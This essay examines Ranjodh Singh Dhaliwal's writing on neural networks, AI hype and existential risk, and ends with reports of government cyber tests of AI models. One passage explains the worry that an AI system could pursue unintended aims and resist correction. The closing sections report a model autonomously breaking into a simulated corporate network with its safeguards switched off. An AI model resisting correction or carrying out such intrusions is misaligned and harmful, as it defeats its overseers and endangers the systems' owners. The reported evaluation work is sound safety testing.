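# Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal on AI hype and existential risk

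## Dhaliwal, his book and what he has said about AI risk

Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal is a media and technology scholar at the University of Basel in Switzerland, where he holds the chair in digital humanities with a focus on artificial intelligence. He studies how ideas about computing form in culture, politics and economic life, and how engineers then build those ideas into machines. *Neural Networks* (2024), which he wrote with the media scholar Théo Lepage-Richer and the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman, traces how a statistical technique came to be taken for a model of the mind. A neural network is a model made of many simple units whose weights change during training on data. Today's chatbots and image generators run on such networks.

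The book came out during a prominent debate about whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Dhaliwal's work bears on that debate only indirectly, because he writes about how people come to believe things about machine intelligence and has published very little on catastrophe. Anyone who wants to know what he thinks of AI risk has to distinguish his own words from those of his co-authors, and both from the general views of his field.

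### From engineering to the humanities

According to his curriculum vitae from around early 2024, Dhaliwal took a degree in computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Indore in 2013, spent a year as a graduate student at the University of Chicago, and then moved to the University of California, Davis. He earned a doctorate in English there in 2021, with a formal specialisation in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make, accept and use scientific and technical claims. He went straight to the University of Notre Dame in Indiana as an assistant professor of English with an endowed chair in digital scholarship. His move to the University of Basel took effect on 1 September 2024, according to the university's *New Professor of Digital Humanities with a focal area of Artificial Intelligence*.

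The word "rendering" recurs in much of Dhaliwal's work. His dissertation was titled "Rendering the Computer", and his main book project is "Rendering: A Political Anatomy of Computation". According to his current University of Basel profile, *Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal*, the project's thesis is that cultural stories, political and economic ideas, and beliefs about knowledge become built into the design of hardware and software. He prefers "rendering" to "representing" because a rendering is openly the work of someone who chose what to draw and what to leave out.

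He also builds software. From 2017 to 2021 he was lead developer on a project at Davis that added a story to Foldit, a game in which players fold proteins for real research, and in 2023 he co-authored VISAR, an AI assistant that helps people plan and draft arguments. The Basel profile lists "small-scale interpretable AI" among his current interests, along with degrowth video games and thirteenth-century Mongolian financial instruments. His doubts about the claims of AI researchers are therefore informed by experience building software. None of this work is research on AI safety, though, and he does not present it as such.

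Dhaliwal works in critical AI studies, which covers humanities and social science research on the politics, history and culture of AI. His 2023 essay "What Do We Critique When We Critique Technology?" appeared in a journal issue devoted to that field.

### What STS asks of a technical claim

A neuroscientist would test the claim that an artificial neural network learns the way a brain does by comparing the two processes. A scholar in STS would ask who makes the claim, with what instruments, whom they have to persuade, and what money or authority follows once people accept it. The scholar can answer these questions without deciding whether the claim is true. Many in the field go further and follow the principle of symmetry, which the sociologist David Bloor set out in 1976. Under this principle, scholars explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause.

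The introduction to *Neural Networks* gives the example of a late nineteenth-century dispute about the nervous system. The Italian physician Camillo Golgi held that it was one continuous web, while the Spanish histologist Santiago Ramón y Cajal held that it consisted of separate cells. Both men studied the same kind of tissue with the same silver stain, which Golgi had invented. Ramón y Cajal was right, but the first conclusive images of the gaps between nerve cells date only from 1955, decades after most scientists had sided with him. Neuroscientists' own histories usually attribute the acceptance of his theory to better microscopes. Dhaliwal and colleagues think that cannot be the whole explanation, since they see little reason to believe that his pictures were more accurate than Golgi's. They point to his closeness to medical practice, the demonstrations he gave on both sides of the Atlantic,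 and the allies he won for the theory in other countries.

None of that makes the neuron any less real. The example shows that explaining why people came to believe something does not refute it. Dhaliwal acknowledges this in his own chapter, writing that his argument is "not about right or wrong knowledge" but about the apparatus around claims to knowledge. The same limit applies to the claim that AI may kill everyone. If a person who makes the claim stands to profit from it, that is a good reason to check it harder, but someone still has to check it, and STS does not supply the tools for that.

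### *Neural Networks* and its ambivalence

The book is a little over a hundred pages long and free to read online. It belongs to a series called In Search of Media, in which two or more authors each take a different approach to a single term. The three authors wrote the introduction together and one chapter each. Lepage-Richer follows the neural network through nineteenth-century anatomy, wartime psychiatry and the computer science of the 1980s. Dhaliwal looks at what he calls parascientific media, meaning the fiction, courses and interviews around research, in which scientists think through ideas and win over the public. Suchman compares the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, with the feminist neuroscientist Gillian Einstein.

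Who wrote which part of the book matters when quoting it. Lepage-Richer wrote the history of race science, and Suchman wrote the sustained criticism of present-day AI methods. Dhaliwal co-wrote the introduction, and the second chapter is the only part he wrote alone.

In the introduction the three describe their attitude as "ambivalence", by which they mean deliberately approaching a case without having decided beforehand whether to criticise or admire it. In their view, the ideas behind neural networks are plainly crucial to the people who work with them, but are also mixed up with problems about knowledge that other scholars have already documented at length. They think a critic who picks a side at the start will lose sight of one or the other. They take the notion from the media theorist Patrick Jagoda, who in 2016 described ambivalence as an "extreme opting in", a way of slowing down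 and staying inside a compromised situation long enough to understand it.

They expect the complaint that this dodges politics, and reply that ambivalence "should not be confused with the lack of a (political) position". They want to identify the conditions that lead people, including themselves, to take positions.

The book seems less ambivalent than its authors set out to be. On the same page as the defence of ambivalence, they declare that they want to "interrupt the hegemonic project" of neural networks, by which they mean the habit of treating the network as the privileged model for brains, machines and complex systems of every kind. That is a political aim, and the chapters are mostly critical. Lepage-Richer ties the neural network to colonial rule and electroshock. Dhaliwal describes online teaching as turning the public into believers. The warmest pages are Suchman's on Einstein,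 who does not build AI.

Still, the method does not favour dismissing talk of danger. A scholar who followed it strictly would ask what leads a company to promise superhuman machines, what leads a researcher to fear them, and what leads a critic to scoff at both, though the authors do not use it this way.

### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no argument or policy proposal, which made it easy for people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the technique, both signed. The AI newsletter Obsolete dates the start of their public warnings about extinction to that month. The heads of the leading AI companies also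 signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The worry behind the sentence is roughly that an AI system could learn aims its makers didn't intend. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and a system can score well while having learned something other than what they had in mind. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers or users intend. In a weak system, a failure of alignment is a nuisance that somebody can fix. People are more afraid of a failure in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, or in something more capable still. If such a system pursued the wrong aims and resisted correction, the mistake might be impossible to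 undo. This is why people call the risk existential, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

Science Friday's *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future* (2025) called AGI the "holy grail" for AI companies and noted that forecasts of its arrival vary with who is asked and what they mean by the term.

The statement exposed a split that had been growing all spring between people who took extinction seriously enough to rank it with nuclear war and people who thought this was a mistake. The critics had different reasons. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered the danger remote and the fear overblown. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had argued in March 2023, in reply to an earlier open letter calling for a pause in training large systems, that talk of imagined future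 minds drew attention away from harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Critical AI studies mostly sides with Bender and Gebru, and Suchman cites their work in her chapter, but that doesn't show that Dhaliwal agrees with them.

The camps of companies and critics overlapped. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, signed a warning of this sort, as Altman did, and then left the company in 2024. He told Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as the technology improved, and he complained of its "move fast and break things" culture. The introduction to *Neural Networks* criticizes the same motto, saying that going faster "only breaks things". The three scholars who wrote it never mention extinction, which Kokotajlo fears, but on speed, at least,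 they share his complaint.

### What is on record

*Neural Networks* disputes one idea that is close to the AGI debate. Many people see neural networks as a sign that human and artificial intelligence are steadily converging. The book suggests instead that researchers built in some of the likeness between brain and machine from the start, because neuroscience and computer science were already borrowing from each other. In their chapters, Lepage-Richer denies that his three episodes show any such convergence, Dhaliwal describes publics who blur the line between the biological and the computational, and Suchman examines where the comparison of brain and computer breaks down.

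All of this concerns likeness rather than danger. Neither the introduction nor any of the three chapters contains an argument about extinction or existential risk. AGI comes up once, when Suchman refers in passing to "so-called artificial general intelligence" while discussing what computer scientists mean by learning.

Dhaliwal comes closest to discussing AI risk in a passage about what he calls neural subjects, people who have come to understand their own thinking in terms of neurons and networks. He writes that such people also regard artificial neural networks as a valid challenge to their own sense of self. He does not develop this remark into a theory of AI fear, though one could argue from it that people who believe they are networks may well see a larger network as a rival.

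Timing explains only part of the silence. Dhaliwal's curriculum vitae lists an October 2022 talk at Notre Dame whose title contains the main elements of his chapter, seven months before the extinction statement. Suchman last consulted most of her online sources on 26 May 2023, four days before the statement. But Dhaliwal was still checking web references in November 2023. Suchman calls Hinton a *former* vice president of Google but does not mention his warnings, although he left that post in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The most likely reason for the silence is that the authors were writing about something else. A history of how an idea took hold does not need a chapter on what happens if machines become very powerful, so the lack of one is weak evidence of what any of the three believes.

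There is little evidence of Dhaliwal's views on AI risk outside his book. Searches under his name turned up no talk, interview or essay in which he says whether he expects AGI or how likely he thinks human extinction is, and none of the publication titles in his CV mention either subject. At Notre Dame he took part in "The New AI", a series from the university's online learning platform, ThinkND. ThinkND described his episode, with John Behrens and two of their students, as a conversation about the challenges, surprises and takeaways of Generative AI in the Wild, a course he and Behrens taught together. His profile in ThinkND's *Meet the Faculty*, which accompanies the series, mentions his research on the history of AI and on ideas of the future in simulation games, but not AGI or catastrophe.

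The most obvious occasion for such a statement was his inaugural lecture at Basel, on 12 May 2026 in the city's natural history museum. The University of Basel's announcement, *On Interpretation and Intelligence*, gives the title, time and place but no summary. The search did not find the text of the lecture, or his piece for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German daily that his Basel profile lists among his publishers. He may have spoken plainly about AGI in either, in a classroom, or in an aside on a recording that a written search would miss, so the evidence shows only that no such statement was found.

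## The book's case against equating neural networks with minds

Dhaliwal and colleagues argue in their introduction that part of the likeness between a neural network and a brain comes from how people draw the network. Before the 1960s, they write, researchers had no agreed way to picture these models. They reprint a page from a 1961 report in which Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist behind an early network called the perceptron, drew one small network in three ways. They add that one could just as well write a network as a series of matrices, which are grids of numbers to multiply together. In their view, the brain-like picture became standard only because people worked for years to make it look natural.

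A single artificial neuron is enough to check the claim about matrices. Suppose it receives two inputs, 1 and 0.5, over connections with weights of 2 and −3. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results: 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5. If a neuron fires whenever its sum is above zero, this one fires. Someone who had never heard of neurons could do the same calculation by multiplying the row (2, −3) by the column (1, 0.5) and checking whether the answer is positive. A second neuron with weights of −1 and 4 would get −1 + 2 = 1 from the same inputs. When the two rows of weights are stacked into one matrix, multiplying it by the column of inputs gives both sums. Computers run large networks as matrix multiplications like this one.

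The authors simplify slightly. Multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by a single third matrix, so a network made only of matrices would gain nothing from extra layers. Extra layers help because the network also tests whether each sum is above zero. But that test is ordinary arithmetic too, so their point still holds.

Still, describing networks with matrices removes one reason to think they work like brains but gives no reason to think they don't, because a change of notation can't settle whether two things are alike. A neuroscientist can describe a living nerve cell in equations that don't refer to cells, and it remains a nerve cell.

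### Universal or malleable

People also see networks as a general model of intelligence because of a theorem. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that a network with just one layer of units between input and output can come as close as anyone likes to virtually any function, given enough units. A function here is any rule that assigns an output to each input. Their networks compute sums of the form

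f(x) = β₁G(w₁·x + b₁) + … + βₙG(wₙ·x + bₙ)

where x is the input, the w's, b's and β's are adjustable numbers, and G is a "squashing function", which never decreases and runs from 0 to 1. The firing rule above is one example. Take any continuous function, a bounded range of inputs and a margin of error, however small. Some network of this form stays within the margin over the whole range.

The reason is easy to see with one input. A unit that switches on at a certain input value produces a step. Subtracting a second step that starts at a slightly higher value leaves a block. Enough narrow blocks side by side can approximate any curve, much as the bars of a bar chart do.

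The theorem has less practical force than its name suggests. Hornik and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also did not work out how many units a given accuracy requires, or how fast that number grows with the number of inputs. The property is not unique to neuron-like units either. Polynomials, which nobody considers models of the mind, can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range.

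Dhaliwal and colleagues object that the result encouraged people to see the network as a universal machine that captures what is essential in any system, with little thought for how redescribing a system as simple units changes it. They prefer to speak of malleability, because people can bend the form to fit almost anything. Karl Deutsch described governments as neural-like networks in 1966, Stafford Beer did the same for corporations in 1972, and Niklas Luhmann did so for whole societies. If the same description fits a government and a brain equally well, its fit is weak evidence about either one.

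This is a good argument against treating the theorem as proof that networks resemble minds, but it doesn't show that networks must fall short of minds. If someone can express a human skill as a function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it. The open questions are how large that network must be and whether anyone can train it.

### Blaming the computer

In the introduction, the authors also make the sharper charge that supporters of neural networks blame every setback in the field's history on too little processing power and expect faster machines to prove them right. If that were so, no failure could count against the idea. Hornik and colleagues came close to providing this excuse. They concluded that any lack of success must come from inadequate learning, too few units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target, none of which is a fault in the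 model itself.

But only the shortage of units has much to do with computing power, and "every setback" is too strong, at least for Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known supporter. In a 2019 interview with *Wired*, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2019), he blamed the disappointment of the 1980s on not knowing how to train networks with many layers. A year later, in an interview excerpted in downes.ca's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he said that AI would need "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" as well as a massive increase in scale.

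Dhaliwal (2026) returned to the subject on his own in *A few notes on the scalar foundations of foundation models*, this time criticizing the technology industry, a better target. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In his account, neural networks lost out early to symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules, and people later recast that loss as a problem of scale. Then the networks won, and ChatGPT surprised most experts. He argues that these two episodes taught the industry to respond to any disappointment by building something bigger.

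Dhaliwal recommends that researchers and communities train small models on their own material, each good at one odd task and bad at most others. This would do less harm to the environment and make them less dependent on a few American companies. The article mentions AGI once, as the "hype hope" that a technologist might see in AI systems, and Dhaliwal does not say whether he expects it.

The case for small models stands whether or not large ones keep improving. But Dhaliwal also says there is "burgeoning evidence" against more scaling, and this claim is weaker. In one of the papers he cites, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that language models' prediction errors fell steadily as developers added size, data and computing power, though each gain required more of these than the last. Larger models have continued to gain abilities since then.

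### From stained cells to software

Lepage-Richer's chapter in Dhaliwal and colleagues' book traces the longer history, beginning with Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who served as a medical officer in colonial Cuba and ranked the island's peoples by race. Under the microscope, human brain tissue looked the same whoever it came from. Lepage-Richer argues that Ramón y Cajal therefore attributed the racial differences he took for granted to the connections between cells. In an 1894 lecture, he claimed that some human groups had larger brains but less intelligence because their neurons were imperfectly connected.

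The American psychiatrist Warren McCulloch comes next. He cut into the brains of cats and injected strychnine into those of monkeys to trace the paths of nerve signals. In 1943 he and the young logician Walter Pitts published the first mathematical neural network, which treated neurons as on-off switches and the links between them as logical operations such as "and" and "not". Computer scientists usually begin the history of neural networks with this paper. McCulloch mainly wanted a physical account of mental illness that would not depend on what patients said about themselves. In a trial funded by a grant awarded in 1944, he gave electroshock three times a week to 25 patients diagnosed with schizophrenia. Some improved and others did not, and he wrongly concluded from this that schizophrenia was two diseases.

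The last episode is set in Canada, where a national research institute funded scattered scientists as a "network" and recruited Hinton, who moved to Toronto in 1986. That year he and two co-authors published backpropagation, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to shrink the gap between its actual and desired output. In an early test, a network had to learn 20 pairs of random ten-digit strings. The Canadian government hoped AI would replace some of its civil servants' expertise. Lepage-Richer sees a parallel between the network, which stores a skill in its connections rather than in any one unit, and the government's wish to store expertise in the organisation rather than in any one worker.

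He calls the idea common to all three episodes "neurality", the belief that mental states are reducible to structures locatable in the brain. He argues that each time, this belief gave somebody a reason to manage other people's bodies or work. He is convincing on McCulloch, whose theory and treatments came from the same laboratory and clinic. The Canadian parallel is looser because it shows that a way of funding research and a way of building software had similar structures at a similar time, but not that either produced the other.

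### Short stories and online courses

Dhaliwal's chapter examines how such ideas become accepted, both among scientists and among people who never read research papers. He borrows the term "parascientific media" from Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, who used it in 2011 for publications that affect how technical knowledge spreads. He extends it to media that may not mention the science at all.

Dhaliwal's historical example is the science fiction that Ramón y Cajal wrote in 1885 and 1886 under the name Doctor Bacteria. In one story a failed scientist, Juan Fernández, asks a spirit for eyes that magnify like a microscope and gets them for a year. He sees the woman he loves in far too much detail. He then makes great discoveries about planets and germs, but nobody believes him. Dhaliwal reads this as a working scientist thinking about why seeing something is not enough to persuade others. Ramón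 y Cajal held the stories back until 1905, when his theory was already gaining acceptance, so Dhaliwal doubts that he wrote them to win allies during a dispute.

Dhaliwal says Ramón y Cajal wrote the stories while the argument with Camillo Golgi was still raging. But the book's introduction dates Ramón y Cajal's theory of separate nerve cells to 1888, two years after the last story, and Dhaliwal does not address this discrepancy. Ramón y Cajal had not yet joined the argument when he wrote the stories, so he can hardly have been using them to work out his side of it, though they may well show him worrying about what a microscope can prove.

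The modern counterpart is Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the Google Brain research team. Ng put his machine learning course online in October 2011, and the next year he and Daphne Koller launched the teaching company Coursera, whose courses regularly drew more than 100,000 students. He was also an early advocate of running neural networks on graphics chips, a controversial choice in 2008. Dhaliwal argues that the courses taught students to see machine learning as a settled subject, then to equate it with AI, and finally to equate AI with neural networks. He also thinks teaching affects the researcher, who must narrow a research problem to divide it into modules and quiz questions, and may then see it differently.

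According to Dhaliwal, the people in an audience like this become neural subjects, who see both themselves and the machine as networks. Many of the students wanted jobs in Silicon Valley, which gave them a reason to accept the outlook of the people hiring. A way of talking could then spread from companies to students and on to the press and social media. Dhaliwal calls this control over discussion a key element of "techno-capitalist cultures". He expects it to close off other directions of research, because people who take AI to mean neural networks will see little to argue about.

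He says he is not drawing "direct causal lines" from one side's media to its victory. He is right to be cautious, because the chapter has no survey of what Coursera's students believed before or after they enrolled. He bases his claim that the courses conflated AI with neural networks on "a quick glance" at the company's old web pages. A simpler possible explanation is that students came to think of AI as neural networks because they saw neural networks outperforming other methods. A neural network won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and the piece that downes.ca excerpts dates the modern AI revolution to that event.

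### Hinton's two answers

Suchman challenges the equation of brain and machine, starting with the 2019 *Wired* interview. Hinton told Nick Thompson, then the magazine's editor-in-chief, that the units in a network are "very loosely models of neurons". Thompson asked when he had realised that the network was an approximate picture of how the brain works, and Hinton replied that he had meant it to be like the brain all along. When Thompson later pressed him about a technique with no known counterpart in the brain, Hinton said he was not trying to model the brain at all, and that his work was "neuro-inspired, not a neural model". He also said in the interview, "we are neural nets. Anything we can do they can do."

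Suchman concedes in an endnote that a brain can serve both as something to model and as an inspiration, but she objects that Hinton makes the strong claim until someone challenges it and then retreats to the weak one. This is easier because "neuron" means both a living cell and a small piece of arithmetic. Hinton repeated the strong claim in a later radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, where he described units that weigh incoming "pings" and said that this was all anyone needed to know how the brain works. The looser wording also persists, as when the journalist Robert Wright (2026) describes neural networks as machines "modeled loosely on the human brain".

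Hinton could consistently hold that brains and networks both learn by changing the strength of connections but differ in almost everything else. That would be a respectable scientific hypothesis, but it would not show that networks can do everything people can do.

Suchman contrasts Hinton with Gillian Einstein, a neuroscientist at the University of Toronto. Einstein studied whether female genital cutting changes the central nervous system, and with it how women walk, hold themselves and experience the world. She worked with 14 Somali-Canadian women, whom she treated as colleagues rather than subjects. The study confirmed effects throughout the body, but standard pain scores, physiological signs and the women's own accounts did not agree in any simple way. In response, Einstein widened the inquiry to hormones, the nerves outside the brain, and culture. She distinguishes kinds of neuron by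 where they sit and what they connect to, whereas in Hinton's account neurons differ only in their weights.

Suchman thinks Hinton holds on to the analogy because of cognitivism, the theory that intelligence consists of representations, inside the brain or mind, of a world outside it. She thinks symbolic AI and neural network researchers share this theory despite decades of rivalry, since both assume from the start that thinking is computation. She therefore expects little from proposals to combine the two approaches.

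Suchman moves from cognitivism to what she calls closed worlds, meaning bounded tasks with fixed inputs and a preset measure of success. Much of her evidence comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. One of his examples is a network that learned to play the video game Breakout, and whose admirers said it had "realized" that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through a wall. Marcus pointed out that the system had only pixels and a score, with no notion of tunnels or walls. Researchers compare such systems on standard benchmarks, and Suchman argues that high scores hide how narrow the tasks are. In her view, more data and faster chips do nothing to close the gap between finding correlations and understanding causes, a claim that AI agents working outside such closed tests have since made harder to defend.

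### How far the argument reaches

A true belief can spread through race science, online courses and loose talk as easily as a false one. Lepage-Richer says his history goes beyond the question of whether artificial neurons are accurate models, and like Dhaliwal, he does not base his argument on accuracy.

Suchman thinks cognitivism is mistaken, but she mostly refers readers to earlier work for the proof, and Einstein's findings don't provide it. A cognitivist can agree that hormones and injuries change how a brain works, and count them as further inputs. Refuting that view would require showing that a person's dealings with the world are part of thinking, not just something thinking depends on. Einstein herself told Suchman that she believes "behavior is organized by brain circuits".

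The book gives good reasons to reject the argument that a machine must think, or soon will, because its makers built it like a brain. It does not show that neural networks can't think, let alone that they can't match people at difficult work, which they might do in some quite different way.

Robert Maddox-Harle, who reviewed Dhaliwal and colleagues' book for *Leonardo* in July 2024, praised the scholarship but called the book "rather disappointing". He found the title misleading and the history of little relevance to the current surge in AI, and he wanted at least two more chapters on that surge. He thought only Suchman's chapter "saves the book", though he seems to have read it hastily, since he describes Einstein as a giant of the computer networks field. But he is right that the book contains little about the systems most of its readers had begun to use. Dhaliwal's 2026 article partly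 fills that gap, though it deals with the size and cost of the models, not whether they think.

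## The claim that AI hype and talk of danger serve the industry

Dhaliwal's bluntest remark about AI companies comes in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (Offert and Dhaliwal, 2025), a short paper he wrote with Fabian Offert of the University of California, Santa Barbara. (A propaedeutic is a preparatory lesson.) They mostly criticise their own field, including themselves. They first circulated the paper in November 2024 and describe their contributions as equal, so its views belong to both of them.

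The remark concerns "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that spreads a company's inflated claims about its product by accepting them. Offert and Dhaliwal describe a kind of unplanned partnership in which critics need alarming developments to write about, and companies use the same developments to make their products look more powerful than they are. They suggest that the boldest example might be the Senate testimony of OpenAI's Sam Altman, which they call "a masterclass on corporate propaganda".

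In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, Altman warned senators that the technology could go "quite wrong" and suggested that a new federal agency license the most capable systems. Offert and Dhaliwal write one sentence about him, citing a podcast interview, and do not examine his testimony. They never mention extinction. Their sentence shows that Dhaliwal considers the warning self-serving, but it does not show whether he thinks it was false.

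### Where critics go wrong

Most of the paper is about habits that Offert and Dhaliwal think weaken criticism of AI. They call these habits casuistries, meaning that a critic settles a moral worry by applying a general theory to a case it doesn't fit.

The most familiar habit is to ask a chatbot a question, get a silly answer and present it as proof that the system doesn't work. Offert and Dhaliwal call this "humanities red teaming", after the security practice of hiring friendly attackers to find weak points. But a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. If a model fails once in every hundred tries on average, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a screenshot of that failure will look just like one from a model that fails every time.

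Offert and Dhaliwal trace the habit partly to a careless reading of Alan Turing. They complain that humanities scholars cite him constantly but run the experiment only once. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from human after five minutes. This prediction is about a rate, so checking it takes many conversations with many people.

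A critique based on a single glitch can also become outdated. Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, even when the prompt asked for "a perfect human hand with five fingers". Critics took this as evidence that the systems could not parse a sentence, and the glitch also appeared in an academic project on whether war photographs were authentic. Developers then fixed it, which in Offert and Dhaliwal's view all but invalidated the critiques that relied on it. They want critics to look for failures that go deeper than a handful of examples.

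They are right that a single output can't show how common a problem is, but it can refute a company's promise that its system will never, for example, give instructions for making a weapon. Rare failures matter most where one is enough to do serious damage, and in those cases a single example is a useful warning.

Offert and Dhaliwal also criticize the habit of treating every model as a black box whose inside nobody can know. They grant that one can't easily tell what a neural network does from its weights. But developers build new models from known parts and earlier models, and that history can be studied. Critics who ignore it can only compare inputs with outputs, and they end up with folk theories that fit their suspicions but have little to do with how the system works.

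The last habit is to picture software as a stack of blocks, as in Jenga, where poking one block reveals the structure of the whole. Their example is Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, an influential study of racism in search results. They agree with Noble that the harms are structural and question only how critics get from one search to that conclusion. Websites constantly test different versions on different users, so the next visitor may be using a different system. They suggest thinking of pipelines instead, since data and the outputs of several models flow into one another and developers keep rerouting them.

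### Interpretability, alignment and the word "AI"

Offert and Dhaliwal are also suspicious of explainable AI, the field that builds tools for working out why a model produced a given output. They argue that its researchers have to maintain the narrative that AI is a black box to promote their methods, which they call "sometimes spurious and quasi-scientific". They quote a claim on an IBM web page that not even the engineers who create an algorithm can explain how it reached a particular result.

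This is a fair complaint about IBM's marketing but a weak one about the research. Cancer researchers depend on cancer for their work, and nobody takes that as a sign that they exaggerate it. Interpretability researchers try to explain the inner workings of neural networks and have every reason to publish what they find. Offert and Dhaliwal cite a 2020 article in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced how individual units in an image-recognition network combine to detect curves and then whole objects. That work looks much like the close reading of complex systems that Offert and Dhaliwal recommend to the humanities.

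Their only comment on alignment is an aside. While urging critics to align their arguments with their audience, they say they are using the word with a critical eye to its "amorphous" sense in the tech sector. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni list "alignment" among terms that combine a narrow technical meaning with a broader everyday one, which they call strategic polysemy, according to an abstract reprinted in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). The word is loose, but one can state the problem it names without using it.

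Dhaliwal's co-author Lucy Suchman takes the argument about words furthest. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing. In a passage quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, she writes of "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters", because people who are unsure what the term refers to assume that somebody else knows. She argues that each dispute over what AI will do reinforces the impression that AI is one powerful agent, so critics who don't question the category help to keep it in place.

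Suchman doesn't deny that the techniques exist, but she wants people to say where a particular system is, how it works and what its effects are. The same standard can apply to warnings. "AI will destroy us" is too vague to check, whereas a claim that a named model broke into a particular kind of network under stated conditions can be proved wrong.

### What a motive can show

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender apply this kind of suspicion directly to talk of extinction in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their claims can be true or false independently of each other. They treat warnings of catastrophe as hype, which implies that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are. They repeat Bender and Gebru's 2023 charge that such warnings distract from real harms, this time citing wrongful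 arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography. They also say that this talk helps companies steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, since John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project. She calls today's chatbots a "parlor trick" because people can't help imagining a mind behind fluent text, and she says salespeople use that illusion to sell unrelated products as AI. The trick has also been effective at attracting investors, she writes, citing worldwide AI investment of $252.3 billion in 2024. If investors fund companies because their AI seems powerful, frightening announcements about AI could well bring those companies money.

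That gives companies a motive, but a motive affects only how much weight their word deserves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and then its maker announces that it is. If the maker had a 90% chance of saying so whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 20%. If the maker had a 90% chance of saying so if it was true but only a 30% chance if it was false, the estimate should rise to about 43%. Neither case is a reason to go below 20%. If a critic shows that a company would have issued the warning anyway, the warning is no longer evidence of danger, but it could still be true.

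### Mythos and the hacking tests

Anthropic's announcement of a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was an unusually good test of the advertising argument. The company said the model was a leap forward in hacking ability and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software. The program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

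Anthropic's Mythos announcement was very good publicity. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. The sceptic did not doubt all of the results, but wanted to know under what conditions the model found the flaws and how much people had helped.

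Two months later, the research group Epoch AI provided some of the answers in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together, finding weaknesses in software and exploiting weaknesses already found. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

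The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The new model may not explain the whole increase, because Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", though it could not say that they had improved sharply in all areas.

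Epoch AI relied partly on figures from Anthropic and its partners. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute still could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

By December the institute had a harder test, which it used on a different company's models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed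 every time.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even so, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not sell AI models, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

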